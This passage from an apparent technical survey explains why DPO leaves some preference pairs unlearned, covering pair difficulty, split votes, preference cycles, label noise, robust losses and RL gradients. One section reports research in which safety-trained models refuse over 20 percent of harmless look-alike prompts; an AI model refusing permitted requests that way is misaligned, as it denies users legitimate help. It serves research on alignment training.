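Even a rank-1 correction to the output layer is enough for one pair. It adds the same pattern of logit changes in every context, multiplied by a number that depends on the context. That pattern can raise the preferred token's logit and lower the rejected token's.

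Several pairs can still conflict at rank 1. Suppose four tokens A, B, C and D are tied after each of two prompts. Raters prefer A to B after both prompts, but they prefer C to D after the first and D to C after the second. To put A ahead of B both times, the multiplier must have the same sign in both contexts, which forces C and D into the same order both times, so one pair stays wrong. Rank 2 can correct all the pairs if the two hidden embeddings point along different lines.

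Adapters in real runs have much more capacity. A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices in every layer of Mistral 7B has about 42 million trainable parameters. A dataset of 7,000 pairs contains 14,000 responses, so there are roughly 3,000 parameters per response. This count doesn't prove that the adapter can fit every pair, but it gives little reason to doubt it.

Much tighter limits on which parameters are trained may matter more. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last transformer block, or only a rank-4 adapter within it. That would be consistent with misspecification, though AuxDPO also did better when they trained every parameter.

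### Models learn pairs in a similar order

The best-known experimental case for a capacity limit comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on each of ten subsets of UltraFeedback and followed the same 300 test pairs in all 40 runs. For each pair, they recorded the step after which $\beta\Delta$ stayed above 0.4.

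The pairs crossed this threshold in a similar order across runs, even with different models and training data. Some pairs therefore seem harder than others for current models in general.

"Learned" has the weaker, relative meaning here. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the main experiments, the threshold is a relative margin of 40 nats. A pair with a deficit of 50 nats could cross that threshold while the policy still preferred the rejected response.

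Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of computation, so Gao and colleagues used a measure that needs less for whole datasets. They trained a model with DPO on half the data, calculated its loss on each pair in the other half, and averaged the results over three random splits. This validation loss correlated at about 0.93 with the average step at which a model learned a pair.

They then trained Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two datasets, with the pairs sorted from lowest validation loss to highest. The models' answers improved at first but got worse once training reached the hardest pairs. On UltraFeedback, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent on average. Training on only the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the order.

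Using Mistral 7B and the smaller of the two datasets, Gao and colleagues tested three other explanations:

- Wrong labels: they reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent of pairs, and the decline remained.
- A sudden change in the data: they mixed random pairs into every batch, which didn't help.
- A poor learning rate: neither raising nor lowering it prevented or delayed the decline.

The label test rules out that most of the hard pairs are mislabelled, but many could still be. Reversing a whole group of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30 percent of the hard pairs had wrong labels, reversing them all would leave 70 percent wrong.

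The paper's examples suggest that some pairs are hard for reasons other than the model's capacity. In one of the three hardest pairs, the prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text, and lists "yes", "no" and "impossible to say" as options. The rejected response is "Yes." The preferred one is a gushing paragraph about passports that never chooses an option. In the easiest pairs, the gushing response is rejected instead. A model that has learned from those pairs to avoid this style will do badly on the hard ones, whatever its capacity.

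### Larger models can use more of the data

To test whether difficulty depends on capacity, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, again from easy to hard. They used a reward model to score the models' answers at several points during training. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the scores from ten runs and took the peak of the curve as the best share of the data to train on.

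| Model size | Best share of the data |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 81.3% |

The largest model could therefore use about 1,200 more pairs than the smallest before its answers got worse. Pairs that were easy for one size of model were mostly easy for the others, but a 7B model did slightly better with its own ranking than with a 3B model's.

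Gao and colleagues used these findings to develop a method called Selective DPO. It trains six extra models on halves of the data to calculate each pair's validation loss, keeps the easier pairs, and runs ordinary DPO on them from easiest to hardest. On UltraFeedback, they kept half of the pairs. The next table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, length-corrected | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama 3 8B, length-corrected | Llama 3 8B, raw |
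|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% |
| Selective DPO with LoRA | 25.4% | 27.4% | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Selective DPO, all parameters | 27.1% | 28.9% | 24.9% | 25.3% |

The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues, so differences in tuning may explain part of Selective DPO's lead. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers, which inflates its raw win rates. Rank-16 adapters scored only 1.7 points lower on Mistral after length correction and 3.8 lower on Llama, although the two versions also used different learning rates and batch sizes.

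Dropping the hard pairs lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Mistral 7B scored 30.4 percent after DPO and 14.5 percent after Selective DPO. Keeping 60 percent of the pairs instead of 50 raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6 percent. Part of the drop came from formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic scoring didn't recognize. But Gao and colleagues also point out that many of the difficult pairs involve mathematics.

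### Distinguishable preferences come first

Some preference pairs can also be harder to learn than others even when nothing limits what the model can represent. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to say whether it would make various statements. For each behaviour, such as agreeableness, the preferred answer was "Yes" for 500 statements and "No" for another 500.

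A behaviour is more distinguishable if the average hidden embedding of its "Yes" statements is further from that of its "No" statements. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable behaviours, whether training changed only the output layer or the whole model. The pattern also held for Mistral 7B.

At the first update to the output layer, every pair has the same gradient weight, so the update is proportional to $b$, the average embedding of the "Yes" statements minus that of the "No" statements. A larger $b$ means a larger step in a useful direction. If the two averages almost coincide, the contributions of the individual statements mostly cancel, leaving a small step.

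When a model learns several behaviours at once, the first update follows the average $\bar b$ of their differences $b_i$, and behaviour $i$ improves in proportion to $\bar b \cdot b_i$. If $b_1 = (4, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, the average is $(2, 0.5)$, so the first behaviour gains 8 units and the second only 0.5. If $b_2 = (-1, 1)$ instead, the average is $(1.5, 0.5)$ and the second behaviour changes by −1, so the first update makes it worse even though a single output layer could learn both.

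Im and Li observed this priority effect in experiments with pairs of behaviours. The loss fell faster for the behaviour with higher priority, and the difference was larger when the priorities were further apart.

Their general theorem is more limited than these results. It sets an upper limit on how far the output weights can move. This limit rises with distinguishability, but a higher limit doesn't by itself guarantee faster learning. Another theorem guarantees progress, but only if each group of embeddings is tightly clustered.

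Im and Li's setting also differs from ordinary preference data. They compare the embeddings of different prompts that share the same two answers, while the CHES score compares two responses to the same prompt. Their result may explain why a model learns some kinds of preference late, but it doesn't apply directly to a pair of long answers.

### Does an effect of size prove a limit on representation?

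Gao and colleagues conclude that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their results show that larger models benefit from more of the data, but do not show that smaller models cannot represent the rest.

Large neural networks can memorize even randomly assigned labels, so a 3B model should easily be able to fit a few thousand pairs. When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia 2.8B past the point of overfitting, many more pairs flipped. These models could therefore represent at least some of the pairs that had looked stuck, and both are smaller than any model in Gao and colleagues' size comparison.

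Gao and colleagues define a pair's difficulty by its validation loss, which they calculate only on pairs that the model has not trained on. A high loss therefore means that the model failed to generalize from the other pairs in the dataset to preferring $y_w$ in this one. We can't tell from it whether the model could fit the pair by training on it.

In one pair of medium difficulty, the prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and only the preferred response has the right total. A small model can memorize that the preferred answer should be more likely than the other. But if it can't add large numbers, training on other pairs won't enable it to identify the right answer. A larger model that already adds correctly can get this pair right without having seen it, and training on the pair is less likely to disturb the model's other answers.

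"Capacity" in this sense means skill, and a model may still easily store a pair that requires skills it lacks. More training on those skills might be enough, whereas only a larger or less restricted model would help if the model were unable to represent the pair at all.

The size comparison uses three models from one family and one dataset, and each best share is the peak of a fitted curve. All the runs used rank-16 adapters, which have more parameters in larger models, so the comparison changes the size of both the frozen network and the trainable part. A more direct test would train the 3B model on only the hard pairs for many epochs. If its loss approached zero and the rankings flipped, lack of capacity could not explain why the model had ranked those pairs incorrectly.

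### When hard pairs are useful

Other researchers have found that difficult pairs can be among the most valuable. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) did the opposite of Selective DPO and kept only the hardest tenth of each dataset. They measured difficulty with a separate model already trained with DPO and chose the pairs with the lowest $\beta\Delta$ under that model, including those where its implicit reward was higher for the rejected response. They then trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with DPO.

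| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.8% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.6% |

The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the hardest pairs matched or beat training on the full dataset every time, but training on a random tenth came close to the full dataset and beat it on Skywork. The hard pairs led the random ones by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test questions, a lead that small could be chance on any one dataset, though the hard pairs led on all four.

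Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with a small reward gap help because they have larger gradients. This holds for the model that selected the pairs, but the model they trained gives every pair the same weight at first, regardless of that gap. The benefit, if it is real, probably has more to do with what the pairs contain.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the value of difficult pairs depends on the loss. They called a pair difficult if its two responses had similar quality ratings. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 easy, medium or difficult pairs from UltraFeedback, the results got steadily worse as the pairs got more difficult.

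MixDPO uses DPO for the easier pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the 7,387 most difficult ones. On Llama 3 8B, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4 percent with DPO to 14.4 percent. In an ablation, fine-tuning on the difficult pairs gave a clearly better length-corrected win rate than discarding them. But the score on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4 to 16.6 percent, and the method was sensitive to its difficulty threshold. When it treated about half of the dataset as difficult, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 3.8 percent, roughly the model's score before any preference training.

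Pang and colleagues also tested Selective DPO on Llama 3 8B. Its raw win rate was much higher than DPO's, at 30.4 against 16.8 percent, but its length-corrected win rate was slightly lower, at 8.9 percent. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, its length-corrected win rate was only 3.3 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for DPO. A gap that large may reflect poor settings more than a flaw in the method, but it shows that the gains don't transfer automatically.

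The success of supervised fine-tuning suggests that the model could learn the preferred responses in these pairs, and that the difficulty was in contrasting them with similar rejected ones. This doesn't show the same for the pairs that Selective DPO removes. Gao and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-4's quality ratings differed little between pairs with low and high validation loss, so rating gap and validation loss probably single out different pairs as difficult.

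## What happens when pairs contradict each other?

A model may fail to learn a pair as part of a dataset even if it could learn that pair alone. The optimizer adds the gradients of all the pairs in a batch, and gradients that point in opposite directions cancel. Each pair's gradient can then be close to full strength while the model's weights hardly change.

### Split votes

Suppose ten people compare the same two responses and six prefer $y_w$. At the start of training, every vote has a gradient weight of 1/2. Six votes push the relative margin up and four push it down, so the net push is a fifth of what ten matching votes would give. As the margin grows, the weight on each of the six votes shrinks and the weight on each of the four grows. The two sides balance when these weights reach 0.4 and 0.6, since 6 × 0.4 = 4 × 0.6. The relative margin is then at the optimum from the earlier formula,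 $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.6}{0.4}$, or about 4 nats for $\beta = 0.1$.

| Share preferring y_w | Initial push, relative to a unanimous vote | Relative margin at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 20% | 4.1 | 0.673 |
| 70% | 40% | 8.5 | 0.611 |
| 80% | 60% | 13.9 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 80% | 22.0 | 0.325 |

If 60 percent prefer $y_w$ and the reference model's deficit is larger than 4.1 nats, the rejected response stays ahead however long training lasts.

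Most datasets record a single vote per pair, so opposing votes usually fall on different but similar pairs. One rater might prefer the shorter of two recipes, while another prefers the longer recipe in a nearly identical pair. A large model could eventually memorize both labels. Until then, it processes the two pairs in much the same way, so their gradients largely cancel.

Published agreement rates give only a rough idea of how common such splits are. Labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each, and an optimal margin shift of 16.5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$. But the rate would also be 73 percent if everyone agreed on 46 percent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The optimum would then leave the margins of the evenly split pairs, more than half of the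 dataset, unchanged.

### Cycles

Labels can also conflict when no two of them concern the same pair. Suppose that, for one prompt, the data contain equal numbers of comparisons in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Let $s_A$, $s_B$ and $s_C$ be the gradients of the three log-probabilities. At the reference model every comparison has weight 1/2, so the three DPO gradients add up to

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big[(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A)\big] = 0$$

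Each response appears in the gradient once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms sum to zero for any network and any $\beta$, so a step on all the data leaves the policy unchanged. With small batches, the policy drifts a little whenever one comparison is more frequent in a batch, and later batches pull it back.

The relative margins of the three pairs in the cycle always sum to zero, and because the DPO loss curve is convex, the average loss is lowest when all three are zero. No policy can therefore bring the average loss on these pairs below 0.693.

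Real cycles are rarely this balanced. If A beats B twice as often as B beats C or C beats A, the gradient of one extra A-over-B comparison remains. With $\beta = 0.1$, the relative margin of A over B then settles at 8.4 nats. The margins of B over C and C over A settle at −4.2 nats, so the model fits those two labels worse than it did before training.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that covers both split votes and cycles. After a small training step, a response becomes more likely if it wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins a smaller share. In a balanced cycle, every response wins half of its comparisons, which is also what the reference model predicts. The rule assumes that updating one response doesn't affect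 the others, so it is only approximate for a real network.

Preferences pooled from several raters can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

The Bradley-Terry model can't represent a preference cycle, because it gives each response a single reward and rewards always form a consistent order. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that IPO does not assume this model. But IPO's gradients also have equal weights at the reference model, so they cancel on a balanced cycle too.

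A general preference model estimates a separate preference probability for each pair instead of giving each response a single reward, so it can represent a cycle. The cycle still has no best response, and so no correct ranking for training to reach. If the goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, the solution for this cycle is to give A, B and C a probability of one third each, as in rock-paper-scissors.

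### Raters with different values

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions. A reward model trained on pooled votes has to combine these contexts into one score per response.

A reward model trained on contradictory preference pairs provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses. DPO uses the same loss with implicit rewards, so the result also applies to DPO if the policy can represent any set of rewards.

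Borda count can reverse a majority preference. Suppose each pair is compared equally often, and 60 percent of raters prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer A to C, and 90 percent prefer B to C. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and B wins 65 percent, so B ranks first. With $\beta = 0.1$, the relative margin of A over B ends at −1.5 nats. With only the comparisons between A and B, it would reach +4.1.

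Pooling also hides how much a choice matters to each person. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot that advises on college admissions asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content. If these users make up 80 percent, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ moves the margin 13.9 nats against the grant information, however badly the other 20 percent need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

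To look for hidden context in real data, the researchers used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful response for one part and the less harmful one for the other. They trained reward models that output a range of scores for each response, then measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. A second version of the method gave lower values in the same order, so the drop after pooling is more informative than any single number.

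The conflict affected which answers the reward models scored higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of these prompts. The figure was 3.7 percent for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25.1 percent for the model trained on both.

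Using the low end of each response's range of scores reduced the problem. In one version, this cut the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 percent without lowering accuracy on helpfulness.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues also used HH-RLHF when they followed individual pairs through training. Training on pairs that raters labelled under the other instruction may have worked against some of the pairs that stayed in the wrong order.

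### Interference between prompts

Two pairs can interfere even if every rater would agree with both labels. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but it looks like a request for help with violence. If a network processes the two kinds of prompt similarly, training it to refuse violent requests also changes its answers to harmless questions like this one.

Suppose the hidden embeddings of a harmful prompt and its harmless look-alike each have length 1, and their dot product is 0.9. The model starts its answer with one of two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful reply. If we count only the update to the output layer, training on a pair that favors refusal on the harmful prompt raises the refusal margin by 0.5 there, in arbitrary units, and by 0.45 on the harmless prompt. An update of the same size from a pair that favors helpfulness on the harmless prompt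 lowers the margin by 0.5 there and by 0.45 on the harmful prompt.

| Pairs in the batch | Change in refusal margin, harmful prompt | Change in refusal margin, harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| 1 harmful, 1 harmless | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 10 harmful, 1 harmless | +4.55 | +4.00 |

With one pair of each kind, both margins move in the right direction, but at a tenth of the speed. With ten harmful pairs for each harmless one, the model becomes more likely to refuse the harmless prompt too, even though the harmless pair trains it not to. This conflict can be resolved, unlike a cycle, because the two embeddings differ and the output layer can learn to separate them, though this takes longer.

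Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this kind of over-refusal after supervised fine-tuning. They trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B then refused more than 90 percent of harmful test prompts, but also more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The two refusal rates rose together during training.

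To explain this, Lu and colleagues estimated the similarity kernel from Ren and Sutherland's theory for the first token of the answer. The similarity between harmful prompts and their look-alikes stayed high and changed little during training. The estimate used only 25 prompts of each type.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the two types of prompt. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. However, the added stage trains the model on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which is also one of their test sets for over-refusal, so the results on the other test sets are better evidence.

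Preference training has the same problem when a preferred answer to one prompt is a rejected answer to another. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive how a pair $(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}_w, \tilde{y}_l)$ affects the preferred answer $y_w$ to a different prompt $x$. The effect on $\log \pi(y_w \mid x)$ is proportional to the dot product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, which is almost always positive, times

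$$\mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde{y}_w] - \mathbb{1}[y_w = \tilde{y}_l] + \pi(\tilde{y}_l \mid x) - \pi(\tilde{y}_w \mid x)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose "Yes" is the preferred answer to $x$ and has a probability of 0.4, and "No" has a probability of 0.3. Another pair that prefers "Yes" to "No" contributes 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = +0.9. One that prefers "No" to "Yes" contributes −1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.9, so the two cancel if their prompts are equally similar to $x$ and their gradient weights are equal.

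The formula also gives the size of the effect in the earlier case, where raising "Sure" on one prompt lowers "Yes" on another. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.2 and "Maybe" 0.05, a pair that prefers "Sure" to "Maybe" contributes −0.15. That is a sixth of the effect of a direct contradiction, but a dataset may contain many more of these pairs than direct contradictions.

Kim and colleagues observed similar spillover between longer responses. After one training step on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, and so did another response with a similar meaning. The probabilities of other responses barely changed. After one step on a whole set of pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, but the experiment doesn't separate that cause from other causes of likelihood displacement.

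### What happens when some labels are wrong?

Random labelling errors have the same effect as split votes. If everyone prefers $y_w$ but 40 percent of the recorded labels are wrong, the data look the same as if annotators had split 60–40. A flip rate of $\varepsilon$ multiplies the initial push by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 here.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40 percent of the labels at random and scored the finished reviews with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, reviews from the DPO model scored 0.88, compared with 0.99 when it trained on correct labels. Ordinary DPO still worked fairly well, probably because sentiment is easy to recognize and most labels still favoured the positive review.

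Labeling errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose which labels to flip based on features of the responses, such as length. They trained Pythia 1B with DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, where preferred and rejected responses differ more clearly. The table shows reward accuracy on correctly labeled test pairs and win rates against the model before DPO.

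| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, accuracy | UltraFeedback, win rate | HH_Golden, accuracy | HH_Golden, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Accuracy fell steadily on both datasets as more labels were flipped, but the win rates didn't follow the same pattern. On HH_Golden, flipping a tenth of the labels cut the win rate by more than half, while accuracy stayed above 93 percent. On UltraFeedback, the win rate hardly changed overall, even though accuracy fell almost to chance. The UltraFeedback run without flips used a larger and less carefully filtered training set, so it isn't fully comparable with the other UltraFeedback runs.

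### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Several methods change the DPO loss to account for a flip rate $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability $1 - \varepsilon$. Writing $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on a pair and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with the label reversed, it minimizes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)$$

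Chowdhury and colleagues point out that this does not recover the loss on correct labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term instead:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label flips, the noise-corrected DPO loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. Chowdhury and colleagues show that training with it takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40 percent, that is 25 times as much.

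Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), from Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair. Its loss is $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)\big)$, where $p = \sigma(\beta\Delta)$ is the policy's implied probability that the label is correct. The next table compares the gradient weights of the four losses at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| p | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
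| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

These weights affect which pairs can change order. cDPO stops raising the margin once $p$ reaches 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$ that is a relative margin of 22 nats, so a pair with a larger deficit stays in the wrong order. rDPO keeps raising the margin however large it gets, which helps with large deficits but also fits wrong labels more strongly. FA-DPO gives a pair almost no weight when the policy's ranking strongly conflicts with the label. This limits the damage from wrong labels but also weakens the signal from pairs that are correctly labelled but hard.

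In the film review experiment, rDPO recovered the full score of 0.99, while cDPO scored 0.83 and IPO 0.82, both lower than ordinary DPO. However, when Xu and colleagues flipped 40 percent of UltraFeedback labels in a pattern, Pythia 1B's accuracy was 47.7 percent with rDPO, 53.9 percent with cDPO and 70.8 percent with FA-DPO. A correction that assumes random errors can't undo errors that consistently favour certain responses.

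FA-DPO also helped larger models. At the same flip rate, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate was 68.5 percent with FA-DPO and 56.1 percent with DPO, while Mistral 7B's was 59.0 percent with FA-DPO and 35.4 percent with DPO. The test favours the method, though, because Xu and colleagues used the same type of statistical model to generate the flips and to estimate them. Without added flips, FA-DPO raised Pythia 1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2 to 73.1 percent but left its win rate unchanged.

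Some labeling errors are deliberate. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes trimmed versions of the DPO loss for datasets in which an attacker has flipped a limited number of labels. Its guarantees hold only for log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a full language model.

### Telling conflicting, mislabelled and hard pairs apart

Neither a high loss nor a flip rate estimated from single labels shows whether a pair is conflicting, mislabelled or hard. The most direct test is to collect more votes on each pair, because reversing a whole group's labels, as in the earlier test on hard pairs, can't show which ones are wrong. New raters split on a conflicting pair. On a mislabelled pair, they mostly agree with one another and against the recorded label, and on a hard pair they mostly confirm it.

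Ten votes are often enough to separate a close split from a clear preference. If 90 percent of people prefer a response, there is a 93 percent chance that at least eight out of ten raters will choose it. If only 60 percent prefer it, the chance is 17 percent.

Quality ratings can help where extra votes are too expensive. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that a single label is the same whether both responses are good, both are bad or one is much better. They add the difference between the two responses' ratings to the loss, so that a larger difference produces a larger target margin. In their experiments with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this gave a higher average win rate than DPO. But a small rating gap may mean that raters see the responses as equal or that they strongly disagree, and average ratings don't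 distinguish the two cases.

If new votes are split, a developer can separate them by rater group or by instruction and train on each part alone. If each part is easier to fit than the combined data, as with the two halves of HH-RLHF, hidden context is a likely cause of the disagreement.

If the votes confirm the label, other pairs may be interfering. Training on the pair alone can test this, and the VPN pair from HH-RLHF, whose margin fell despite its own strong gradient, would be a good candidate. A relative margin that rises in isolation but not in the full run points to interference. Comparing gradients can then identify the source, because if the loss gradients of two pairs have a negative dot product, a small step on one raises the loss on the other.

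## Does reinforcement learning reach pairs that DPO leaves unlearned?

Reinforcement learning can teach some of these preferences, mostly when the model already sometimes writes answers of the preferred kind. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the two recorded responses, however unlikely they are. In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the pair. The policy then trains on its own responses, so the preference can be lost at either stage.

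### Does the reward model learn the pair?

A reward model learns from many pairs, so it may misrank a particular one. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts. A stronger reward model labeled all the pairs, so the labels did not reflect disagreement among raters. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy, a Pythia 2.8B model, rather than from UltraFeedback. The table shows three of them.

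| Training pairs written by the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

Even with consistent labels, these reward models misranked between 24 and 41 percent of pairs. Reinforcement learning depends only on the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses, which was at most 66 percent. If the reward model scores the rejected kind of answer higher, training reinforces the wrong ranking.

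### Why the gradient vanishes when rewards are nearly equal

The last column of the table shows how much the reward varies across the policy's responses to a prompt. This variation limits how fast the policy can learn.

Suppose that responses have one token each, and let $V$ be the average reward of the policy's responses to a prompt. Raising the logit $z_y$ of a response makes that response more likely and all others less likely. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

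$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

The gradient is small if the response is rare or if its reward is close to the average. Adding up the sizes of all these derivatives gives the average distance of a reward from $V$, which can't exceed the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards:

$$\sum_y \left|\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y}\right| = \mathbb{E}\,|r(y) - V| \;\le\; s$$

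If every likely response earns about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, however bad that reward is. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a similar limit for responses of $T$ tokens:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\,T\,\gamma\, s^{2/3}$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The same limit applies to PPO at the start of each of its iterations.

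Suppose the preferred response has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 1, while all other responses have a reward of 0. The standard deviation of the reward is about 0.01, and the gradient on the preferred response's logit is about 0.0001. If the response had a probability of one half, the gradient would be 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning would give the rare response's logit a gradient of almost 1, and DPO would start with a gradient of $\beta/2$ however rare the response is. Strongly pessimistic pairs are therefore harder for reinforcement learning in this respect, because the model rarely writes anything better than the rejected response.

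Razin, Zhou and colleagues checked how common such prompts are in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had low rewards with almost no spread, and PPO raised the reward on these prompts less than on others. On the question-answering dataset NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

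Too few samples could also explain this result, so the researchers built small classification tasks in which they could calculate the exact gradient over all possible answers. The models first learned several random labels for each example, then had to learn a single correct one. When the correct label was not among the earlier ones, reinforcement learning made little progress even with exact gradients, so more samples per prompt would not have helped. Supervised fine-tuning quickly reached the maximum reward in the same cases.

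A short supervised stage before PPO helped much more than changing the reinforcement learning settings. On NarrativeQA, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.10 alone and 0.54 after supervised fine-tuning. Higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and a bonus for varied output all lowered the training reward. When the supervised stage used 40 percent of the steps and only 1 percent of the examples, PPO still reached 96 percent of its result after full supervised fine-tuning. The models are small by current standards, and none of the rewards came from human preferences.

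The 2025 experiments use an RLHF-style reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues took the stronger model that had supplied the labels and shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order. It still ranked every pair correctly, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, so a reward model can learn a preference perfectly and still train the policy slowly.

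Reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's improvement after one epoch, while the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. These correlations are rough because the comparison included only six reward models, counting the altered one. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, where a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

### GRPO and the sampling limit

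Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_r}$$

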